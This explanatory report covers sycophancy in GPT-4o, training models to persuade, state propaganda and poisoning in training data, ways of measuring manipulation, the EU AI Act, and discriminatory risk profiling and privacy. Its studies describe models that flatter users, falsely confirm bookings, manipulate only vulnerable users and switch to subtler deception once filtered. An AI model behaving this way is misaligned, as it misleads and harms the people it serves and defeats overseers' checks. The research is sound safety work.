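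OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, and it cannot show how much of the effect came from the ratings because several changes were made at once.

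OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had probably helped to cause it. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions.

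Flattery remained a problem after one update was withdrawn. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship. According to The Decoder, participants still preferred the flattering models. Users' approval is therefore a poor guide in conversations where flattery does harm.

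Some open models had learned most of their flattery before preference training began, so ratings are not its only source. Developers should measure flattery at each stage of training so that they don't blame the ratings for what the model had already learned.

### Training for persuasion

A campaign or a sales team might want a model that changes people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how training models to persuade affects them, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed a political issue with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, mostly using another AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

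The researchers tried two methods on open Llama models. In the first, they trained the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift the listener's opinion most. The last row of the table compares two versions of GPT-4o that differed in OpenAI's own post-training, the details of which are not public.

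| Change in training | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version to March 2025 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The second method raised the persuasive effect of the smallest Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of this size can run on a laptop, so large companies' safeguards do little to prevent someone from doing the same. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion.

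Persuasion is not manipulation if it works by giving people good reasons. These models appeared to give good reasons, but their factual claims became less accurate as they made more of them. The most persuasive replies contained many factual claims, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across the experiments. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

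The falsehoods were probably a by-product rather than the reason people changed their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. This is mildly encouraging for developers with a legitimate reason to persuade, such as promoting vaccination. Rewarding a model for changing opinions does not reward it for being truthful, but developers could also penalize each false claim, and the model might become only slightly less persuasive. The experiments did not test such a penalty.

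### Propaganda in the training text

Governments try to influence what people read, and language models are now trained on the same text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this influence in China in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had either scripted or distributed through an official app, and searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text taken from the web, for long matching passages.

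Over 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

Companies do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models for signs that they had been trained on the state's articles. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from those articles and asked it to continue. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Newer models completed considerably more of them when the team repeated the test.

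Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They gave Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model with little Chinese in its training data, extra pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents. All three sets made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, but the articles scripted by the state had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from the same newspapers on the same subjects had less effect, so the difference did not come simply from training on Chinese news.

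The evidence for commercial models is indirect. They answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models gave more favourable accounts of governments with tighter control of the media. Waight and colleagues accept that each result could have other explanations, and they think the influence so far has been unintentional, because the Chinese government wrote the articles for Chinese readers and developers happened to collect them.

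A Russian operation known as the Pravda network looks more deliberate. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood the training data of language models rather than to reach human readers, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model. The number of articles does not show whether models learned from them. A chatbot that repeats one of the network's stories may have learned it in pretraining or found it through a web search, and people who study the network's influence can easily confuse the two. The tests of memorised phrases and extra pretraining suggest that models in the Chinese case learned the material in training, but neither test covered the Pravda network.

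A chatbot may repeat a false story because the model learned it in training or because the chatbot found it through web search. Developers need to know which, because cleaning the training data will not stop a search engine from returning the same page. They can find out by asking the same questions with web search on and off. If the false story disappears when search is off, they need to correct how the chatbot chooses its sources. If it remains, the model has probably learned it.

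Planting text or ratings to change a model's behaviour is called data "poisoning". Propaganda can have a similar effect even when it isn't meant to change a model. Developers can guard against both by knowing where their data came from and limiting how much any single source or group of accounts can contribute.

### How researchers measure manipulation

Developers need a test for manipulation before they can tell whether a remedy works. The Google DeepMind study described earlier separates propensity, how often a model uses manipulative techniques, from efficacy, how much it changes what people believe or do. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements. One group of participants talked to a model secretly instructed to promote one option and use manipulative techniques. A second group talked to a model that had the same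 secret goal but was told not to deceive and was given no instruction to manipulate. A third group read cards that favoured one option.

To measure propensity, the researchers used another AI system to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions. The latter model still had a hidden goal, so 8.8% is not a rate for ordinary use.

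The researchers measured efficacy by recording changes in opinion and asking participants to act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. In the policy domain, both models changed opinions more than the cards did. The two models did not differ significantly from each other, even though one used manipulative techniques more than three times as often. The effects were strongest in finance and weakest in health, where the model without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening existing opinions. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company learns little about how its chatbot will affect Indian patients by testing it on American voters.

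The study's measure of efficacy includes honest persuasion, because the researchers counted every change of mind. The funds and supplements were fictitious, so the participants faced no real danger. Large trials with people are also too slow and expensive for a developer to run for every version of a model.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers a cheaper test with simulated users. It contains 1,000 scenarios, such as a consumer choosing a product or a person seeking emotional support. One model plays the user for four turns, and an AI judge scores the tested model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, for a maximum total of 150. The judge also reads the tested model's written reasoning, which the user never sees.

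Of the 13 models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged above 30. These were among the more capable models, but GPT-5.4 was just as capable and scored lower, so manipulation does not seem to be an inevitable result of capability. Flattering feedback was among the most common strategies. Flat denial of facts never occurred in 13,000 conversations, perhaps because ordinary safety training penalizes it, but vaguer tactics such as confusing the user were fairly common. The scenarios include a private instruction that gives the model an objective, so these scores do not describe normal use.

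The simulated users yielded most in the conversations with more emotional blackmail. In the Google DeepMind study, real people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast is a good reason to doubt that simulated users yield to the same pressures as people. CogManip also used versions of GPT-4o as both user and judge, so any weakness they share would affect the whole test. CogManip is better suited to comparing two versions of a chatbot than to estimating harm.

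Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity can miss manipulation aimed at a few people. Williams and colleagues ran such tests on the model that targeted 2% of users, and its scores did not change. Developers should therefore also test a model on conversations like those it was trained on, and compare how it replies to users who differ only in how dependent or easily led they seem.

### Limiting the weight of user ratings

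The GPT-4o case suggests giving users' ratings less weight in the reward. Suppose a developer scores an honest answer 1.0 for quality and a flattering one 0.4, while users' approval averages 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If approval makes up half of the total reward, the honest answer earns 0.75 and the flattering one 0.65. The flattering answer earns more only if approval's weight exceeds 60%.

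A weight that is safe on average can still fail for some users. If a vulnerable group rates the honest answer 0 and the flattering one 1, then at the same 50% weight the flattering answer scores 0.7 and the honest one 0.5. The model could learn to be honest with most people and flatter those most at risk. Developers therefore need to check the balance within user groups and conversation types, as well as overall.

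A more precise method is to keep the ratings but penalize the model when it agrees with a false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* calculates the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement. In the flu example, this penalty is 0.41, equal to the whole advantage that raters gave to agreement. It returns the model to its original rate of agreeing in 20% of answers but does not reduce that rate. A similar penalty reduced flattery in an earlier experiment that the paper cites, but the paper's own version is untested. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply only hints at it, and the model may learn wordings that the detector misses.

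Developers could also discard bad conversations before training. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove those in which the model behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to replace false claims of success with a subtler deception, steering users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to detect.

Ignoring users altogether would lose useful information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and asked models to repair them. A small model fixed 78% of the answers when given a simulated user's comment, compared with 43% without one. For a large model the figures were 96% and 86%. Among the cases that the large model repaired only with the comment, an AI judge preferred the repaired answer just 55% of the time. A company that replaces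 its users with an AI judge may therefore miss real mistakes. A sensible compromise is to give full weight to comments that identify a specific error and little weight to bare approval.

### Raters who judge long-term interest

Users rate an answer before they know whether it helped. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not explain how or publish results. A developer could ask a sample of users a week later whether the advice had helped. By then, the person with the imaginary booking would know it wasn't real. This would correct many short-sighted ratings, but it would be slow, and the people who had suffered most might be the least likely to reply.

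Another option is to have independent raters judge the answers instead of the users who asked the questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that training produces more flattery when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because people favour replies that share their misconceptions. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually knows nothing about a paid rater and so cannot tailor its manipulation to them. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper compares the two kinds of rater in an experiment.

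Independent raters would need training. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people manipulative and neutral replies in 11 scenarios. Participants readily noticed false claims of authority and intrusions on privacy, but often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness. A few preferred manipulative replies they found comforting. Raters should therefore answer specific questions, such as whether the reply corrected a false belief or left out a serious risk, instead of judging which reply is better. They need to see what the model did as well as what it wrote. Even a careful expert who could not see the booking tool's error message would give the false confirmation full marks.

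### Checking the sources of text

The first check for propaganda compares web addresses with a list of known outlets. The developers of TildeOpen filtered Russian state propaganda from their data, and cite the list of restricted sites kept by Latvia's media regulator as one basis for identifying it. They believe they were the first to describe such filtering for a language model.

Filtering by a list of web addresses will miss most copies of state articles. In the Chinese data, only 12% of the documents that matched state articles came from a known government or news site, and the rest had spread to other parts of the web. Developers can find these copies by searching for long shared passages, as Waight and colleagues did, and then remove them or keep only one of each. The extra-pretraining experiment suggests this would probably help, but it tested adding propaganda to a model rather than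 removing it from the original data.

Removing state media from training data has a drawback in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. Deleting that much text could make a model worse at the language. It might also remove ordinary news and local vocabulary, just as some filters remove harmless writing about minorities. Governments also control state media to very different degrees, and a developer that removes one government's outlets but keeps another's has made a political choice. The developer should publish the list of removed outlets and the reasons for it. For languages with little text online, capping the share of state media and adding independent writing, including translations, is probably better than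 a ban.

### Training on reasoned examples

The remaining remedy is to show the model good conduct and explain the reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although advising someone else is a different task from acting well oneself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

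That test's result is a reason to try training on reasoned examples, such as a reply that tells a user why their plan is risky, paired with the reasons for telling them. But the test did not measure manipulation, so it cannot show that a model trained this way will flatter or mislead people less.

Training on good examples may also fail to offset a bad reward. When Williams and colleagues mixed general safety data into their training on user ratings, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly decreased, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. The model scored better on standard safety tests, which made it look safer than it was. Their safety data consisted of preferred and rejected answers without explanations, so examples that include reasoning might work better. Developers who use such examples should still correct the ratings, and should repeat the tests for manipulation after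 the last round of training, since later rounds can undo the examples' effect.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Point (a) of its first paragraph covers manipulative techniques, and point (b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. A regulator has to prove every element of one of them:

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
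|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Material distortion, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Material distortion |
| Decision | One the person would not otherwise have taken | No separate requirement |
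| Harm | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely |

The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, and according to the Act's preamble, nobody needs to have intended the harm. A company would therefore have a weak defence if it claimed that the model learned the behaviour from the ratings, although the word "purposefully" in point (a) leaves some room to argue.

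The threshold of significant harm excludes much of what researchers call manipulation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. A chatbot that falsely confirms a cinema booking would almost certainly fall below the threshold. One that persuades a recovering addict to take drugs again could well exceed it, but the regulator would have to show that the chatbot had distorted the person's decision, not merely failed to prevent it. Point (b) might not apply, since its list of vulnerabilities does not include being lonely or easily led.

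Tests before release can supply only part of this proof because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers cannot ethically cause participants significant harm. Their methods can show that a model uses manipulative techniques and changes decisions, but evidence of harm will usually have to come from complaints and incidents after release.

The ban in Article 5 is only weakly connected to training data. It applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so a developer does not breach it merely by collecting ratings that reward flattery. It also does not require anyone to examine those ratings. The data-quality duties in Article 10 cover high-risk systems, which general-purpose chatbots normally are not. Training records matter mainly as evidence. If a company's files show that approval rose as warnings disappeared from the model's answers, and that the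 company released the model anyway, a regulator can more easily argue that the manipulation was not accidental.

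## Preventing negative profiling

Public authorities often build risk scores from records they already hold, such as benefit files and the results of past investigations. These records show whom officials investigated and what they found, which is different from who broke the rules.

Suppose a city pays benefits to 10,000 people, 2,000 of whom belong to a minority, and 3% of each group have broken the rules. Inspectors check 1,000 people a year, 400 of them from the minority. If they choose at random within each group and recognise every violation, their records will look like this:

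| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Broke the rules | 60 (3%) | 240 (3%) |
| Checked | 400 | 600 |
| Violations found | 12 | 18 |
| Violations found, as a share of all recipients | 0.6% | 0.23% |

If a developer treats everyone without a recorded violation as honest, the trained model will rate the minority as 2.7 times as risky as the majority, even though both groups broke the rules equally often.

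The developer could train only on the people whom inspectors checked, as Rotterdam did. In this example that removes the gap, because 3% of checks found a violation in both groups. But it works only if inspectors choose people the same way in both groups. If they check majority members after specific tips and minority members in neighbourhood sweeps, the two rates will mostly reflect the quality of the tips. And once inspectors use the scores to choose whom to check, a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing can increase the distortion.

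The fraud label is also doubtful, because fraud requires intent and inspectors mostly record errors. Amnesty International contrasts this with credit card fraud, where a bank that suspects a stolen card can ask the customer whether they made the payment, and so soon has a fairly reliable label. Proving that a benefit claimant meant to deceive can take years and a court case, so authorities often count mistakes as fraud. A model trained on such labels will flag people who are likely to fill in a form wrongly, such as those with irregular working hours or complicated households.

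### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits to about 583,000 households, according to the country's data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. In 2013 the tax authority introduced a model that scored applications for risk. According to Amnesty International, the model's developers compared past applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its risk score.

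One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. The technology news site Computable points out that nationality did not affect a parent's entitlement, which depended only on living in the country lawfully. The model also used low income combined with a high claim, which particularly affected single parents.

The authority treated many parents harshly after minor errors or missing paperwork, and some after no mistake. It demanded repayments that pushed families into debt. Computable reports that thousands of people were wrongly labelled as fraudsters, and compensation schemes have since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

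The regulator examined three ways in which the tax authority had used nationality, and found all of them unlawful:

- It kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities. It should have deleted these in January 2014, but in May 2018 its systems still listed 1.4 million people with dual nationality.
- It used nationality as an indicator in the risk model.
- It used nationality in investigations of organised fraud.

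The regulator also found the second and third uses discriminatory, though it did not call them racial discrimination. Amnesty International, however, concluded that the model discriminated directly on grounds of race. In a November 2021 decision, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) listed breaches of the GDPR's requirements that processing be lawful and fair and have a valid legal ground. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to the tax publisher Nextens. A parliamentary committee titled its report on the affair *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights notes that in 2019 an official advisory committee had already written about institutional bias.

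Deleting nationality would have ended the most obvious discrimination, but the model would still have learned from officials' judgments of which applications were incorrect, and low income would still have raised some parents' scores. The tax authority also needed a better label than those judgments and a less severe response to a high score.

### Amnesty International's case for a ban

In June 2026, Amnesty International argued that no redesign could make such systems acceptable in policing, migration or social security. It said that fraud and criminal intent are difficult to measure, and that marginalised people are overrepresented in records of violations because they are more likely to depend on benefits and to have been checked before. Removing ethnicity from the data would still leave proxies such as spending, living arrangements and missed medical appointments.

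In Denmark, for example, officials told Amnesty International that they would regard an address with "far too many residents" for its size as a sign of fraud. Families with a migrant background more often live with several generations in one home, so a rule about crowded addresses singles them out without mentioning origin. In France, the family benefits agency scores recipients in a population of 32 million. Low income, unemployment and working while disabled all raise a person's score.

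Many governments say that an official, not the model, makes the final decision. Amnesty International answers that the unequal treatment has already happened by then, because the score has made someone a suspect and exposed them to an investigation.

Human rights law permits unequal treatment if it has an objective and reasonable justification. For grounds such as race, courts demand "very weighty reasons". Amnesty International argues that a statistical correlation cannot meet this standard because it may have no causal explanation. It says the same standard rules out saving money as a justification. It also considers profiling unnecessary because authorities could choose people at random, which would interfere less with equality. Its proposed ban on such profiling would cover simple hand-written rules as well as trained models, even if a human makes the final decision.

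Some Dutch official bodies have reached similar conclusions. In May 2026 the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission on discrimination and racism, called on the government to replace data-driven profiling with fair alternatives such as random selection. It found little convincing evidence that profiling works better than other methods. Beckerman (2026), in *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, asked parliament to tell the government to carry out the commission's recommendations. In 2025 the police's scientific advisory board advised against further attempts to predict individuals' criminal behaviour, but the police leadership rejected that advice, saying it could not ignore developments in AI.

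Amnesty International's argument is strongest where a score based on personal traits leads to something as intrusive as a home visit. Amnesty International is less convincing when it says that authorities should presume a correlation is spurious until someone has established the cause, because an unexplained correlation can still help inspectors find errors. But it has a good case that such a correlation does not justify treating a particular person as a suspect, which is the harder question. Its examples may not be typical, since they come largely from systems that journalists and campaigners investigated because something seemed wrong. Governments could address that doubt by publishing evaluations, but they have published very few.

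### Scores, officials and random selection

Defenders of risk scores point out that the usual alternative is an official's judgment. Von Ungern-Sternberg, in *Discriminatory AI and the Law*, notes that prejudice and stereotypes affect human decisions too, and that algorithms might help avoid and detect hidden discrimination. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. An auditor can test a model on thousands of cases before anyone uses it, which is hardly possible with an official's judgment.

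Officials may also fail to correct a model. In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to assess how likely a violent partner is to attack again. They can raise its rating if they think it is too low, but a 2014 study cited by Amnesty International found that they left the automatic result unchanged in 95% of cases.

Defenders also argue that inspectors are scarce and should be sent where they will find the most violations. Suppose the city in the earlier example buys a model that finds violations in 9% of checks, three times the rate for random selection. The model still directs 400 of the 1,000 checks at the minority, and the rate is 9% in both groups.

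| | Random, 1,000 checks | Score, 1,000 checks | Random, 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Honest people checked | 970 | 910 | 2,910 |
| Chance of a check for an honest minority member | 10% | 19% | 30% |
| Chance of a check for an honest majority member | 10% | 7% | 30% |

If the city has only enough staff for 1,000 checks, the model finds three times as many violations as random selection but checks only 60 fewer honest people. It also nearly doubles the chance that an honest minority member is checked. If the city instead needs to find 90 violations, random selection requires 3,000 checks, and even honest minority members are less likely to be checked under the model. They are still 2.7 times as likely to be checked as honest majority members, which is the comparison relevant to discrimination law.

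Most authorities are in the first situation, because staff numbers limit how many people they can check. The model in the example is also more accurate than some real ones. Amsterdam's model was hardly any better than its caseworkers, and Amnesty International quotes a legal scholar who described the accuracy of American sentencing scores as "only modestly better than a coin toss".

Random selection gives everyone on the list the same chance of a check and requires no sensitive data. Several countries already used it for benefit checks in 2010, according to a World Bank report that Amnesty International cites. But nearly all the people it selects have done nothing wrong, so it is tolerable only if the check is light. An authority could start with a letter asking for one document and reserve home visits for cases with concrete evidence.

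It could also act on facts about the claim itself, such as two payments for the same month or an income that differs from the tax records. Amnesty International's definition of risk profiling is aimed at selection by group probabilities, not at conduct that concretely indicates fraud. The boundary is unclear because most people with a duplicate claim probably made a mistake. A letter is a sensible first response in those cases as well.

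### What a random sample can establish

Amnesty International recommends random selection for checks, but it objects to using random samples as "ground truth", the correct answers against which developers test a profile. The dispute arose over the fraud checks on Dutch student grants mentioned earlier, for which the agency used type of education, age and distance from the parents' home.

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, compared these criteria with the results of random checks. It found no statistical support for using education or age. Distance helped predict misuse of the grant, but it was closely related to students' migration background, so Algorithm Audit judged it inappropriate too.

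Amnesty International objects that the agency had no documented reason for choosing these criteria, and argues that this should have been enough to reject them. It adds that random sampling removes only the bias in who gets checked. Inspectors may still treat an honest mistake as fraud, and poorer students may make more mistakes because the rules don't fit their circumstances well. Algorithm Audit replied that its standard also requires a "clear and substantive relationship" between a criterion and the risk, which Amnesty International considers too vague.

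Amnesty International is right that a random sample cannot justify a profile by itself. But the sample helped discredit one, since it showed that two of the three criteria had no support even by the agency's own standards. An authority can therefore use random checks to test its current method, but it should not treat a correlation in the results as justification for targeting a group.

### Profiling from ordinary writing

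Rotterdam's model needed a file with 315 inputs, but a language model can profile someone from a few paragraphs they wrote for another purpose. Researchers call this attribute inference, which means deducing something the person never disclosed. The security study *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) separates it from two other threats to privacy. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. In data extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce memorised text.

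*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which someone complains about traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout", a crowded mall before Maghrib (the sunset prayer) and paying 28 for karak tea and snacks. The writer names no country, but the place, the drink and the price together point to Qatar. The writer also remembers coming home from school to watch a sporting event in 2010, which narrows down their age.

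Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early measurement of this kind of profiling in *Beyond Memorization*. They asked language models to infer attributes such as location, income, age and sex from 520 public Reddit profiles. GPT-4, then the strongest model, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. Removing names and places with a commercial anonymisation tool did not reliably prevent the inferences.

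The 85% measures how often GPT-4 matched the answers of human readers who had studied the profiles, counting only attributes about which those readers were fairly confident. It is therefore not the success rate for everyone who writes online. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so the figure describes an early stage of the technology.

Later models applied the method to pictures. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reports that in April 2025, people gave ChatGPT photographs of dim bars and street corners, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models often identified the location correctly. It also found that only 5.8% of published research on the privacy of language models dealt with this kind of indirect inference.

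The newest tests come closer to everyday use. *InferPriv* (2026) gives the attacker only one message that an AI assistant has written for its user, and three guesses at a private attribute of the user. Repeating a practical request does not count as a guess. If an assistant writes to a hotel, "My guest needs a small fridge and meals at fixed times," the correct answer would be the illness behind the request, perhaps diabetes.

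*GraphProfiler* (2026) tests inferences about a person drawn from a collection of their texts, and links each inference to the passages that support it. In its comparison test, the model may answer "Unknown" and must not guess from stereotypes. This rule is useful because a model that has to answer will often rely on stereotypes. An employer that used such a model to guess applicants' health could reject some people for illnesses they do not have.

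The scoring rule also affects how alarming a result looks. If income has four possible bands, three different random guesses will include the right one 75% of the time. A test that allows three guesses should therefore also report the accuracy of the first guess, and compare both figures with chance.

### Protecting the people in the training data

The simplest protection is to collect less data. The Dutch tax authority needed only a yes-or-no answer on whether a parent lived in the country lawfully, and could have done without the parent's nationality. Organisations should also delete old fields on time, because the next person who builds a model can use any field that remains in the database.

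Pseudonymisation limits the damage if someone steals the training data. But a model trained on records labelled "applicant 4172" learns the same relationship between nationality and risk as one trained on records with the applicant's name.

Developers of language models can search their training text for personal data such as telephone numbers, addresses and names, and remove or mask it. This makes it harder to extract somebody's details from the finished model. This filtering works best for data with a regular format. A story about an unusual illness in a small town may identify a patient without containing any name or number.

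Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of training. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε controls the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a very small allowance for cases in which it fails. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. With ε = 8 the factor could be almost 3,000, so a company that advertises differential privacy should also state its ε.

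To meet the guarantee, developers usually limit how far any single example can change the model's weights, then add random noise to each change. This reduces accuracy most for small groups. For example, if an agency publishes the number of people in each group with standard noise for ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 people. That is 0.07% of a group of 20,000 but 28% of a group of 50.

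Something similar happens in training, where the noise is the same size for everyone but a small group contributes fewer examples to outweigh it. The model also tends to predict that group's members worst, so their examples would change the weights most, and the limit cuts those changes most. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that accuracy fell much more for underrepresented groups, including darker-skinned people in a system that classified faces by gender. A developer who adds differential privacy should therefore repeat the bias tests afterwards.

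Machine unlearning is meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never been trained on certain records. Retraining without those records is certain to work, but it can be very expensive. One compromise is to divide the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their predictions. If someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model that used their record, at about a twentieth of the cost. But each model is trained on fewer members of a small group, so accuracy for that group may suffer.

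For a large language model, developers more often suppress the unwanted material through further training. This is cheaper, but it is hard to prove that the material is gone. A model may stop giving a person's address in answer to one question but still give it in answer to another.

### Why these measures do not stop inference

Staab and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. A hook turn is a way of turning across traffic that is strongly associated with Melbourne, so a model can guess where the writer lives. If the writer moved there last month and has never appeared in any training data, developers have no record of them to mask, protect with noise or unlearn. The model can still make the guess from the writer's sentence and a public fact about Melbourne that no developer would want to delete.

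The same is true of risk scores. Von Ungern-Sternberg points out that the people whose data train a profiling model may be completely different from those it later profiles. If thousands of records suggest that applicants with poor Dutch make more errors, differential privacy will hide each applicant's contribution but preserve the overall pattern. Its designers intended this, because a method that also hid general patterns would produce a useless model. Deleting one family's record will not change the pattern either.

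Preventing inference therefore requires measures at the point of use, such as rewriting text before sending it. One model infers the writer's attributes, another rewrites the passages that revealed them, and the two repeat this until the first can no longer infer them correctly. For example, "waiting for a hook turn" might become "waiting at a junction". *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) runs the same inference attack before and after such changes, which is a better test than counting the names a tool has removed.

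Some clues have to stay because the message would fail without them. A guest who needs a step-free room must say so, even though the request may reveal a disability. The recipient must then limit how it uses that information.

An organisation that scores people can adapt the earlier test for proxies to free text. It selects people whose health or origin it may lawfully know, gives a language model exactly what the scoring system receives about them, and asks the model to guess their health or origin. If the guesses are much better than chance, the organisation can remove the revealing input or replace it with a few specific questions.

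Developers can also train a chatbot to refuse requests to profile someone. Refusals may stop a casual user, but a determined one can ask for a summary of the "writer's background" or use an open model without the restriction. Refusals also don't prevent a hiring system from lowering an applicant's score because of clues about their health, without ever stating a guess about it.

### Limits in European law

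Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses special category data.

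In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The Court rejected the argument, which companies had relied on, that a score is only advice and the lender makes the decision. It also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it to be protected.

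This reasoning could apply to some fraud scores. If officials almost always investigate the people whom a model ranks highest, the ranking may well count as the decision. It is less clear that an investigation affects someone as significantly as being refused a loan. The case would be much stronger for a home visit or suspended benefits than for a letter asking for a payslip.

In February 2025 the Court decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, about a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit as poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the company had used her data to produce that rating. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the company could tell her how different data would have changed the outcome, for example that she would have passed with two more years at the same address.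 If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

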